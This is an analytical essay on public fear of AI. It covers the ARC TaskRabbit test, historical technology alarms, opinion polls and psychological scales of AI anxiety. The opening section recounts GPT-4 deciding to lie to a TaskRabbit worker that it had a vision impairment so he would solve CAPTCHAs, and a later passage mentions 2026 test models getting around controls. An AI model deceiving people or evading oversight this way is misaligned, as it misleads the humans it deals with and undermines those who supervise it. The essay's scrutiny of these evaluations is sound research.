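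The fullest description, with a transcript, is the Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*. The researchers told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account for it with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They gave it an account on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, along with a false name, Mary Brown, and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 could not use the web, so a researcher typed and clicked as it directed and described each page to it. GPT-4 wrote the advertisement, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account.

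The login page then showed another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 planned to pass it to another copy of itself, which would not have worked. A researcher replaced that step with one pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 went back to the worker, who solved the puzzle, and the site produced one more. The worker then asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 generated reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, and then told him it had a vision impairment. He solved the second puzzle too. GPT-4 gave him five stars and a 10% tip, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time it returned to the login page, and the researcher ended the test.

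So people supplied the task, the identity, the money and a crucial hint, and the attempt failed. Nobody in the transcript told GPT-4 to lie. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems found unintended solutions, also concludes that humans helped heavily but the model chose to lie. That conclusion is somewhat uncertain, because ARC withheld the exact wording of its prompts, and giving the model a false name already invited it to pretend.

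OpenAI had already left out most of these details before any journalist covered the story. Its version, a few lines in the system card (a safety document) attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), omitted the supplied account, the hint and the expired puzzle. It kept the fact that the model had been prompted to reason out loud. In the same document, OpenAI warned that its examples were "cherry picked" and reported that ARC had found the model "ineffective" at replicating on its own.

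In his *New York Times* essay *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?*, Harari (2024) mentioned the prompt to reason aloud but left out the account and the hint. He concluded that GPT-4 could manipulate human emotions and opinions to achieve its goals. On the television programme *Morning Joe*, he also left out the prompt to reason, and a presenter called the story terrifying. Other writers added details. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Can Lie on TaskRabbit* said the model had posed as a blind TaskRabbit worker, but it had posed as the customer. A columnist in The Spectator Australia wrote that the chatbot lied partly "to protect itself". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, labels the case as an AI pursuing its own goals against human ones, although ARC had set the goal.

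Some mistakes also made the story more reassuring. Futurism reported that the model was prompted to conceal that it was a robot, mistaking GPT-4's own output for an instruction from the researchers. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) returns to the transcript and calls Harari's version "wildly misleading". Four days after publication, the magazine corrected its description of how people had guided the model, but the corrected text still credits OpenAI's researchers with work that ARC did.

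The Quanta essayist plays down the lie because a chatbot produces statistically likely text, and poor eyesight is a likely reason for a woman to need help with a CAPTCHA. That may well explain where the excuse came from, but the worker was still deceived, and a fraudster could use the same ability. The retellings did exaggerate GPT-4's initiative and its success. Anyone who became afraid because they believed a machine had thought up the whole scheme should be less afraid of GPT-4 after reading the transcript. However, the transcript is one hand-picked run of a 2023 model and is very weak evidence about later systems, some of which got around controls during tests in 2026.

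### Orben's cycle of technology panics

In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. The psychologist Amy Orben uses this case in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) to ask why such worries keep coming back. According to Future, a magazine run by an investment firm, Orben had found that digital technology had only a tiny association with teenagers' well-being, about the same as that of eating potatoes.

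Her cycle begins when a new technology spreads and people start to worry about what it does to others, usually children. Politicians gain attention by taking up the worry, but they pass the question to scientists. The scientists have no general theory to carry over from the previous technology, so they start almost from scratch and repeat the same basic studies. By the time they have solid results, it is too late to guide policy, and attention has moved to a newer technology, as it did from radio to television and then to video games and smartphones.

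Sociologists have an older term for part of this, "moral panic", which Stanley Cohen used to describe a burst of public alarm in which the media and officials exaggerate a threat to society's values and demand controls. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the idea to successive new media, including novels and magazines. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary written for the think tank CSIS, goes further and treats alarm about AI as "hysteria" that companies and pundits exploit for attention.

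AI does not fit the pattern well. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) points out that moral panics normally come from outsiders who condemn a disliked group, whereas the leading voices on catastrophic AI risk include the heads and chief scientists of the companies that build it. The paper's explanation is that alarm works as marketing, because a product that could end civilisation must be powerful. The Quanta essayist suspects that system cards serve the same purpose. Companies may well benefit in this way, but rejecting their warnings for that reason is the genetic fallacy, and a system card written as advertising would be unlikely to include the word "ineffective".

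Orben's cycle describes how societies handle a worry, and it would operate whether or not the worry was sound. In an announcement from the University of Cambridge, Orben and J. Nathan Matias warn that science cannot keep up with digital technology and that this leaves society exposed. Research that slow can neither confirm a harm nor rule it out in time.

### When fear led people into greater danger

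Some people argue that fear of AI is mistaken because people were wrong to fear earlier technologies. Nuclear power is one of the best examples for this argument. Hannah Ritchie of the research site Our World in Data estimates the deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity, roughly the yearly use of 150,000 people in the European Union. She puts the figure at about 24.6 for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power, including the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl vary widely, but even the higher official ones would leave nuclear power far safer than coal.

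People tend to see nuclear power as a dread risk, meaning one that is uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary. Acting on that fear can cause harm. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues (2022) estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because fossil fuel plants replaced the lost electricity and polluted the air.

Public alarm is one reason nuclear plants have such strict safety rules. Nobody knows what the death rate would have been without those rules, so the low rate does not prove that the fear was pointless. Deaths per terawatt-hour also leave out the risk that a civil programme helps a country build nuclear weapons.

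After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying and some drove instead. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated how many extra road deaths this misdirected fear caused by comparing the number of fatal crashes in each following month with the average for the same month in the previous five years. His 2004 paper estimated about 350 extra deaths in the last three months of 2001, and in 2006 he estimated about 1,500 over twelve months. Roughly 250 passengers and crew died on the four hijacked planes.

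Gigerenzer's figure depends on the assumption that road deaths would otherwise have stayed close to their earlier level. Jenny Su and colleagues (2009) disputed the cause, arguing that stress among drivers near the attacks explained the crashes better than extra mileage. If Gigerenzer is right, the travellers' mistake was to avoid flying out of fear without considering how dangerous driving was.

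### The year-2000 bug

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so that 2000 would look like 1900. In the late 1990s experts warned that banks, power grids and air traffic control might fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong, and the bug became a common example of a false alarm.

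It is hard to say whether the alarm over the Y2K bug was justified. The bug was real, and some systems that engineers missed did fail. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But the economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that had prepared very little got through almost as well as those that had spent heavily. Defenders of the spending reply that the late starters relied less on computers and could use repairs that others had already paid for.

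Both sides of the Y2K debate are probably partly right. Engineers prevented a good deal of harm and also fixed many things that could have waited. New Year's Day 2000 was quiet, as it would have been if the repairs had worked or if there had never been much danger. If no biological attack occurs, it will be just as unclear whether AI developers' safeguards against biological weapons prevented one or there was never much danger.

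### Lead and asbestos

In October 1924 five workers died of poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that was making tetraethyl lead, an additive that helped car engines run smoothly. Newspapers called it "loony gas", several cities and states banned it, and public health doctors warned that exhaust would slowly poison whole towns. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General then found no good grounds for a ban and asked for further research, most of which the industry funded. Drivers burned leaded petrol for decades. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues (2022) estimated that leaded petrol had lowered the American population's IQ by a total of about 824 million points, or between two and three per person.

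Asbestos has a similar history. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that its dust was injuring workers. Britain did not fully ban asbestos until 1999, and the diseases it causes still kill about 5,000 people a year there.

In both cases, someone warned of the harm early and was right. The public and governments were too calm, partly because the harm took years to appear and no single death could easily be traced to car exhaust. People who expect AI to erode skills or friendships have this kind of harm in mind, which is hard to dramatize in a film.

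### Which cases get into the argument

People can make alarms about technology look foolish by citing novels, radio and video games, or justified by citing lead, asbestos and tobacco. To learn how far to trust alarms in general, someone would have to collect them before knowing how they turned out, then count how many proved right. Nobody has a complete list. False alarms are easy to forget, and some true ones, such as the worry about asbestos, are no longer called alarms because everyone now agrees with them.

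In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had cited as false alarms. They found only four in which regulators had clearly acted against a risk that didn't exist. In many of the others, the danger was real or the science remained unsettled. The result needs some caution because the report set out to defend early action and the 88 cases are not a random sample of alarms. It does show that lists of supposed false alarms can be unreliable.

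AI also resembles different technologies in different respects. The worry that chatbots will spoil children's attention is close to Orben's cases, and her history is a good reason to ask for strong evidence before believing it. The worry that a model could help someone make a weapon has much less in common with past worries about radio. Some people worry most about a technology that kills everyone. No history could include such a case, because nobody would have survived to write it, so its absence from the record is very weak evidence of safety.

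Even if an honest count showed that most technology alarms were false, that would not settle the argument. Suppose nine in ten had proved false. With no other evidence, a person would give the next alarm a 10% chance of being true, and by Nesse's smoke-detector reasoning that is more than enough to justify a modest precaution against a very large loss. But we have much more evidence about AI, and evidence about what the systems can do should soon outweigh any average taken from past alarms about radios and refineries.

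## What opinion polls show

Opinion polls can show how many people worry about AI, what they worry about, and whether the worry changes as AI systems do, but not whether AI is dangerous. To detect a change, pollsters have to ask the same question for years. Most surveys of attitudes to AI give only a snapshot, according to Our World in Data. Pew Research Center's series of surveys in the United States is a useful exception.

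### Concern among Americans since 2021

Pew Research Center has asked American adults six times whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the percentage who felt more concerned than excited, overall and by age.

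| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two weeks before the December survey began, and the chatbot became famous over the following months. A change of wording can't explain the jump, because only the 2021 version of the question opened with a sentence describing AI as programs that learn human tasks (Pew Research Center, 2026). Since 2023 the total has stayed within two points. Chance alone could produce that variation, because the June 2026 survey of 3,488 people had a margin of error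 of 1.8 points.

Overall concern stayed flat between 2023 and 2026, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Margins of error are wider for a single age group, but the older group's concern fell in three consecutive surveys. For the first time, a majority of adults under 30 are more concerned than excited, and the share who are more excited has dropped from 25% in 2021 to 11%.

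Expectations about work have also become more pessimistic. The share of adults who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 61% to 73%.

### Why the total has stayed flat

AI systems can do far longer and harder tasks in 2026 than in 2023, yet the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI is the same. One explanation is that people became alarmed when ChatGPT appeared and their concern hasn't responded to evidence since then.

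Another explanation is that Pew's question is too coarse. Suppose that in 2023 a woman rated her concern at six out of ten and her excitement at four, and now rates them at nine and four. She would give Pew the same answer both times. So would a man whose concern and excitement had both doubled.

Many Americans did not expect AI to progress so quickly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults conducted between 19 and 23 March 2026, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 8% said more slowly. By Carlsmith's rule, people who fully expected the progress had no reason to become more worried when it arrived, but about half the country had at least some reason to reconsider how worried they were. Faster progress could also bring benefits sooner, as well as harms.

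Other questions suggest that many people did reconsider. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) compares answers from April 2025 and March 2026 on whether "AI will do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% to 55%. The share expecting more good fell by only four points, so most of the increase seems to have come from fewer people having no opinion. Over the same period, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%.

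Opinion can also shift and then return to where it was. Napolitan News Service (2025) published three surveys of registered voters about whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. "Good" led by one point in June 2023, by 20 in July 2025 and by one again in December 2025. Comparing only the first and last surveys would miss this change.

The coarse question and the opposite shifts among age groups therefore explain Pew's flat total better than the idea that the public has stopped paying attention. But people whose opinions changed may have been reacting to headlines, a weak job market or rising electricity bills rather than to evidence about AI, and none of these polls can separate those causes.

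### Chapman's list of fears

Chapman University in California runs one of the few polls that ask about fear itself. Every year it asks Americans whether they are "very afraid", "afraid", "slightly afraid" or "not afraid" of each item on a long list, and it ranks the items by the share who give one of the first two answers. The blog Joyful Public Speaking (2025) points out that this ranking shows how common a fear is, which may differ from how strong it is. An item that many people are "afraid" of can rank above one that fewer people are "very afraid" of.

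In April 2026 Chapman surveyed just over 1,200 adults about their fears. "AI harming the political process" ranked third, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, with 49.7%. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* described AI as "climbing the ranks" because it had never been in the top ten before.

That first appearance doesn't show that fear of AI rose, because several of the AI questions, including the two that reached the top ten, were new in 2026 and have no earlier figures for comparison. Chapman University had asked about AI before, contrary to a report in Popular Science (2026). *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) found that 46.8% feared AI replacing people in the workforce, and the figure was 49.2% a year later. That 2.4-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance in surveys of about a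 thousand people.

A high rank also depends on how much people fear everything else. Many fears scored higher in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) than the leading fears did in 2026. Corrupt government officials came first in both years, but the share of people who feared them fell from 69.1% to 61.1%. AI's effect on politics was the third most common fear in 2026, at 51.9%, but the same share would have put it thirteenth in 2025. Popular Science notes that the margin of error, 3.79 points, leaves the order from third to tenth place uncertain.

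### Before and after the incidents of summer 2026

The OpenAI and Anthropic test incidents became news in July 2026. Pew's June survey, Quinnipiac's March survey and Chapman's list all came before the news, so they can't show any reaction to it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys with the same core questions, but the second ended on 19 July, too early to capture much of the reaction.

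The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for the American news outlet Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI, and 31% wanted it to continue. The news that week was unusually alarming, as an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive had called for a slowdown. The poll may have caught a temporary peak in fear, but nobody can tell without an earlier poll that used the same question.

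Pollsters came closest to repeating a question before and after the summer when they asked about the pace of AI. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked a similar question in a poll published in October, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

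| Answer | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too quickly, or too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slowly | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | no figure reported |

The two questions are too different to measure a change of a few points in either direction, although a very large surge in alarm would probably have shown up. The top row suggests that the incidents changed nothing, but Pew offered "not sure" as an answer. Among those who chose another answer, 75% said "too quickly", which would mean that concern about the pace later fell by about ten points. It probably didn't, since unsure people who have to choose may well settle on "about right".

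Concern did rise on one question that the Associated Press repeated. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) cites the agency's finding that about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment in September 2026, up from about half in 2025. Rogue test models are an unlikely cause, since Americans had spent the year arguing about the electricity and water that data centres use.

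### Why a share of worried people is not a probability

A poll result such as "63% see a risk" gives the share of people who see a risk, not how likely they think it is. If every resident of a town is worried and puts the chance of disaster at 2%, the average estimate is 2%. In another town, only one resident in five is worried, but each of them puts the chance at 50% and everybody else puts it at zero. The average estimate there is 10%, five times as high as in the first town, although far fewer people are worried.

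Poll results on human extinction depend heavily on what the pollster measures. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* covers a 2025 survey on how likely extinction was. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September under the same title as the March release, measured concern.

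| Poll | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Survey in Android Central, 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Survey in Jain, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

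The highest 2026 figure, from after the incidents, is nearly three times the lowest, from before them, but this doesn't show that fear nearly tripled, because the polls asked different questions. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could consistently say that it is unlikely, that the risk is moderate and that she is concerned. Without changing her mind, she would count as worried in the two September polls and as unworried in the other two.

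Even the strongest answer in the Politico poll is hard to interpret, because two articles word it differently. The Blaze reports that 17% of respondents believe AI "will almost certainly destroy humanity", while *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they are almost certain it "could". The first wording is a forecast close to 100%, but the second is compatible with a chance of one in a thousand. Landymore's headline also presents a judgement of risk as a feeling, and his article reports that about a fifth of the sample saw a very small risk or none.

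Coverage of Quinnipiac's March poll made a similar mistake. The headline of Birnbaum's article, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, is about how likely harm is, but Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good and didn't mention probability. The article also calls the rise from 44% to 55% an 11% increase, when it is a rise of 11 percentage points, or 25%.

### How the question changes the answer

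In Quinnipiac's March telephone poll, 80% of people said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. About a week later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults online to tick all the words on a list that described their feelings about advances in AI, and only 47% ticked "concerned". Opinion can't have changed that much in a week. "Somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give an interviewer who has just raised the subject, while someone ticking words online may choose "cautious" (54% did) and leave "concerned" blank. So 80% is probably too high for the share of Americans with a worry about AI that matters to them, and 47% may be too low.

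Some poll questions encourage fearful answers. For its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for stricter rules on technology, asked 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. 63% said yes. The word "could" makes it hard to say no, and the examples bring to mind harms that many respondents may not have been thinking about. The question also doesn't measure how likely respondents think such uses are.

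Agreement bias is the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. If 15 people in 100 agree with everything, a statement that nobody believes will still get 15% agreement. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable ones. At least a fifth therefore agreed with both. Both statements can be true, but agreement bias would produce the same overlap. A better check is to offer statements that can't both be true. On one such pair in the survey, 45.4% agreed that AI would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse. These add up to less than 100%, so agreement bias may be present but there is no clear sign of it.

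The format of a poll question can also hide fear. In the survey that Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. These voters may care about AI but worry more about prices and health care, although Jain's title says they "don't care". Others may care but think nothing can be done. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, mentioned *The Terminator*, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". When AP-NORC asked directly about AI priorities, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

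People are also more pessimistic about jobs in the country than about their own. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of those in work were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025. Both answers can be right, because if AI removed one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs but most workers would keep theirs.

### Differences between countries

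Americans are among the most worried about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea and a median of 34% across all 25 countries. American polls are therefore a poor guide to opinion elsewhere.

Americans and South Koreans use much the same technology, so at least one group could be misjudging the danger, but the gap doesn't show whether Americans overestimate it or South Koreans underestimate it. Confidence in government may explain part of the gap. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively. People may reasonably worry more about the same technology if they think nobody will control it. Translation can also shift the results, because the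 words for "concerned" and "excited" aren't equally strong in every language.

### Whether people who use AI fear it less

In Chapman's 2026 data, 46% of people who used AI every week feared that it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of people who didn't use it. Using AI may make people less afraid, or people who already fear it may avoid using it. Age, education or a job in technology could also affect both use and fear. Marketplace's reporter said he "couldn't tell from the data" whether familiarity leads to trust or technology enthusiasts were optimists to begin with.

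In other polls, fear doesn't simply decline with familiarity. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be excited about it, by 44% to 12%. Learning about AI may strengthen both feelings, or people with strong feelings may read more about it. The poll didn't test how much respondents actually knew.

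Use of AI has grown quickly while concern has stayed level. Gottfried and colleagues found that 18% of American adults used ChatGPT in 2023 and 44% in 2026, though Pew changed the question slightly in the last year. Pew's measure of concern was 52% in both years. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 70% of people called themselves knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024, and that more people than in past years thought AI did more harm than good.

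These trends are too weak a test to show that use doesn't reduce fear. If becoming a user lowered a person's chance of being worried by nine percentage points, the size of Chapman's gap, the extra 26% of adults who became ChatGPT users between 2023 and 2026 would lower the national share who are worried by only about two points (0.26 × 9 ≈ 2.3). Pew's surveys could barely detect a fall that small, and a few frightening headlines could cancel it out. The rise in concern among under-30s is harder to reconcile with the idea that use reduces fear. It has been faster than in any other age group, even though adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. As with the effect of frightening stories, only random assignment could settle whether use reduces fear.

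## Psychological scales and comparisons of experts with the public

Polls show how many people worry about AI, but not which of its features frighten them or why some people are more afraid than others. Psychologists study both questions by asking people to rate many related statements and looking for patterns in the ratings.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s and 1980s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues developed the psychometric method of studying risk. They asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether the people exposed can control the danger, how new the hazard is, and whether it could kill many people at once. In a 1987 article, Slovic described ratings of 81 hazards on 18 qualities.

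Many of these qualities are correlated. For example, people tend to rate the same hazards as both uncontrollable and catastrophic. Slovic's team used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces a group of related ratings with a single score, and found that two scores captured most of the differences between hazards. The first, dread, is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary. The second, unfamiliarity, is high for hazards that seem new, hard to observe, poorly understood by scientists and slow to cause harm.

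| | Less dreaded | More dreaded |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Bicycles | Handguns |
| Unfamiliar | Microwave ovens | Nuclear reactor accidents |

The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed annual deaths more closely. When several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth.

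Dread partly reflects severity, so it is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose one technology kills one person every year, and another has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people at once. Both are expected to kill an average of one person a year, but someone may reasonably think that losing a whole town is worse than 10,000 separate deaths.

AI probably belongs with the unfamiliar and dreaded hazards. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, describe it as typically high in novelty and low in perceived control, but they base this on earlier research and did not ask people to rate AI alongside other hazards. Several features of AI make the placement plausible. Most people can't see how a model arrives at an answer, and employers, banks and governments use AI on people who never chose it. Some of its feared harms, such as the loss of skills,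 would appear slowly, and another, extinction, would be as catastrophic as possible.

"AI" covers many different hazards. A route planner on a phone is familiar and voluntary, while an autonomous weapon is neither. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may find AI much more familiar and still dread a loss of control. This may be one reason Americans' concern stayed level while many more of them began to use AI.

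### The AI Anxiety Scale

Slovic's method compares hazards. To compare people, researchers often use the AI Anxiety Scale, which Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang published in 2022. It has 21 statements in four groups. A person rates each statement from 1 to 7, so the total runs from 21 to 147.

| Group | Number of statements | What a high scorer is anxious about |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | Having to learn how AI works and how to use it |
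| Job replacement | 6 | Losing work to AI or becoming dependent on it |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | AI being misused, malfunctioning or getting out of control |
| AI configuration | 3 | Humanlike machines, such as humanoid robots |

People with the same total score can have very different fears. A retired man who dreads having to learn new software scores 69 if he gives 7 to every statement about learning and 1 to everything else. A young illustrator who expects to lose her living also scores 69 if she gives 7 to every statement about job replacement, 4 to those about misuse and loss of control, and 1 to the rest. More than a third of the statements are about learning, which is not a danger in the sense that fraud or unemployment is.

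The term "sociotechnical blindness" comes from a 2017 article by the philosopher Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a psychiatric review, explains that they argued misunderstanding contributes to anxiety about AI. In their view, people picture AI systems acting alone and forget the humans who build and run them. People also confuse a program's autonomy with a person's and misjudge how technology develops. Some fears do rest on misunderstanding. For example, people frightened by popular retellings of the TaskRabbit test didn't know how much the researchers had helped GPT-4.

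But the four statements in this part of the scale measure whether a person fears that AI will be misused or get out of control, not whether they have overlooked the role of people. A security engineer who is worried because she has spent years studying how companies deploy AI agents would get a high score for "blindness". That label treats her worry as a misunderstanding before anyone has checked whether it is correct. A researcher who cites high scores as evidence that people fear autonomous AI because they misunderstand it would therefore be assuming the conclusion.

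Researchers disagree about what the label means. Jo describes this part of the scale as covering human dependence on AI and the exclusion of people. Uğur and Dursun (2025), in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, define it as the sense that society is overlooking AI's risks and biases. This nearly reverses the original idea, since the anxious person now attributes the blindness to everyone else.

Uğur and Dursun surveyed 1,151 adults in 2024 and found that sociotechnical blindness, measured as fear of what AI could do, was one of the two strongest predictors of general anxiety about AI. They adapted the statements for both measures from Wang and Wang's scale, so the result may show little more than that the two measures overlap.

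To find out whether ignorance causes the fear, researchers have to measure knowledge separately. *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) came close to doing this with a survey of 159 Americans about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. If fear of the singularity came mostly from ignorance, people who can program should be much less afraid of it. The correlation between lacking programming skills and fear was only 0.14, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, and it could have been due to chance. This is weak evidence against a large effect of ignorance, because the sample was small and many programmers know little about AI.

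Researchers can make the same mistake about optimism. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence*, a study of 543 people, introduces a measure of excessive optimism about AI, in which people neglect its dangers. Scores overlapped strongly with answers to simple questions about whether people viewed AI positively or negatively, so a high score may just mean that someone likes AI. Researchers can't tell from a questionnaire that someone is too optimistic about AI unless they already know how dangerous it is.

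### Personality, loneliness and confidence with technology

Some people see more danger than others in almost everything. Rafe and colleagues sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their pattern of answers to nine questions about AI risk in a Pew survey. The most alarmed group made up 29.1% of the sample. Groups that were more worried about AI also rated driving hazards such as speeding as more serious in their own communities. Since speeding has nothing to do with AI, a general tendency to see danger probably contributes to both worries. But some people choose the strongest answer to any survey question, which would produce the same correlation.

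Neuroticism is the tendency to easily feel worry, sadness and other negative emotions. Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues (2022) found that it was the only one of the five main personality traits consistently linked to negative attitudes to AI in both Germany and China, and that the links were small.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 US residents in June 2023 for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. Neurotic and lonely participants had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact, while people familiar with technology had more favourable ones. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, gives the direction of these links but not their size. Causation is also unclear. Loneliness may make people gloomy about the future in general, or lonely people may have found chatbots a poor substitute for friends.

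Confidence with technology and use of AI seem to have opposite links with anxiety about AI. Uğur and Dursun found that people who felt able to understand and use technology were less anxious about AI, even after adjusting for age, gender, employment and use of AI. Yet people who used AI were slightly more anxious than those who didn't, by about 0.17 to 0.29 standard deviations on three of the nine measures. With gaps of that size, a randomly chosen user would be more anxious than a randomly chosen non-user about 55 to 58 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. People may use AI daily without feeling confident with it, for example because their employer requires it. The study recruited volunteers partly through mailing lists and social media, so the results may not hold for the general population.

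Gender differences are also modest. In the survey by Coelho and colleagues, a randomly chosen woman would be more afraid of the singularity than a randomly chosen man about 64 times in 100.

In the same survey, fear and belief were related but distinct. Fear of the singularity correlated at 0.51 with expecting bad consequences from it, but only at −0.30 with a favourable attitude to AI in general. Many people evidently like current AI but fear what it may become. The researchers modelled fear as a cause of people's expectations, but a single survey can't show whether people expect harm because they are afraid or the other way round.

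These links are mostly too weak to predict how any particular person feels, and they don't show whether neurotic people overestimate the danger or calm people underestimate it.

### When worry becomes a clinical problem

AI anxiety is not a psychiatric diagnosis. Jo treats it as a stress response that can worsen existing problems, and advises clinicians to find out whether a patient's fear is based on a realistic risk or is persistently out of proportion to it. Jo also advises them to ask whether the patient avoids work or information connected with AI, whether evidence can still change the patient's mind, and whether the worry disrupts sleep, work or relationships or leads to suicidal thoughts.

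A clinician has to ask both whether a fear is justified and whether it is impairing, because a justified fear can still do harm. A translator who worries that software will take her work has an ordinary worry if she looks into other careers and sleeps normally. But if she lies awake most nights, stops opening emails from clients and no longer sees her friends, she needs help, even if she is right about the software.

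Some of the treatments Jo recommends depend on the fear being exaggerated. In cognitive behavioural therapy, a patient who thinks AI will completely replace him at work learns to consider a more balanced thought, for example that AI may take over some of his tasks but his judgement and relationships will still matter. This is true for many patients, but it may be false comfort for a translator whose clients have already switched to software. A therapist can't tell from a patient's symptoms whether the balanced thought is true for him.

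Acceptance and commitment therapy avoids this difficulty because neither the patient nor the therapist has to decide whether a fearful thought is true. The patient practises noticing that she is having the thought that AI will make her fail, and then does what matters to her anyway. Jo also suggests limiting how often patients check for news about AI, since people who search repeatedly for reassurance may find alarming stories and feel worse.

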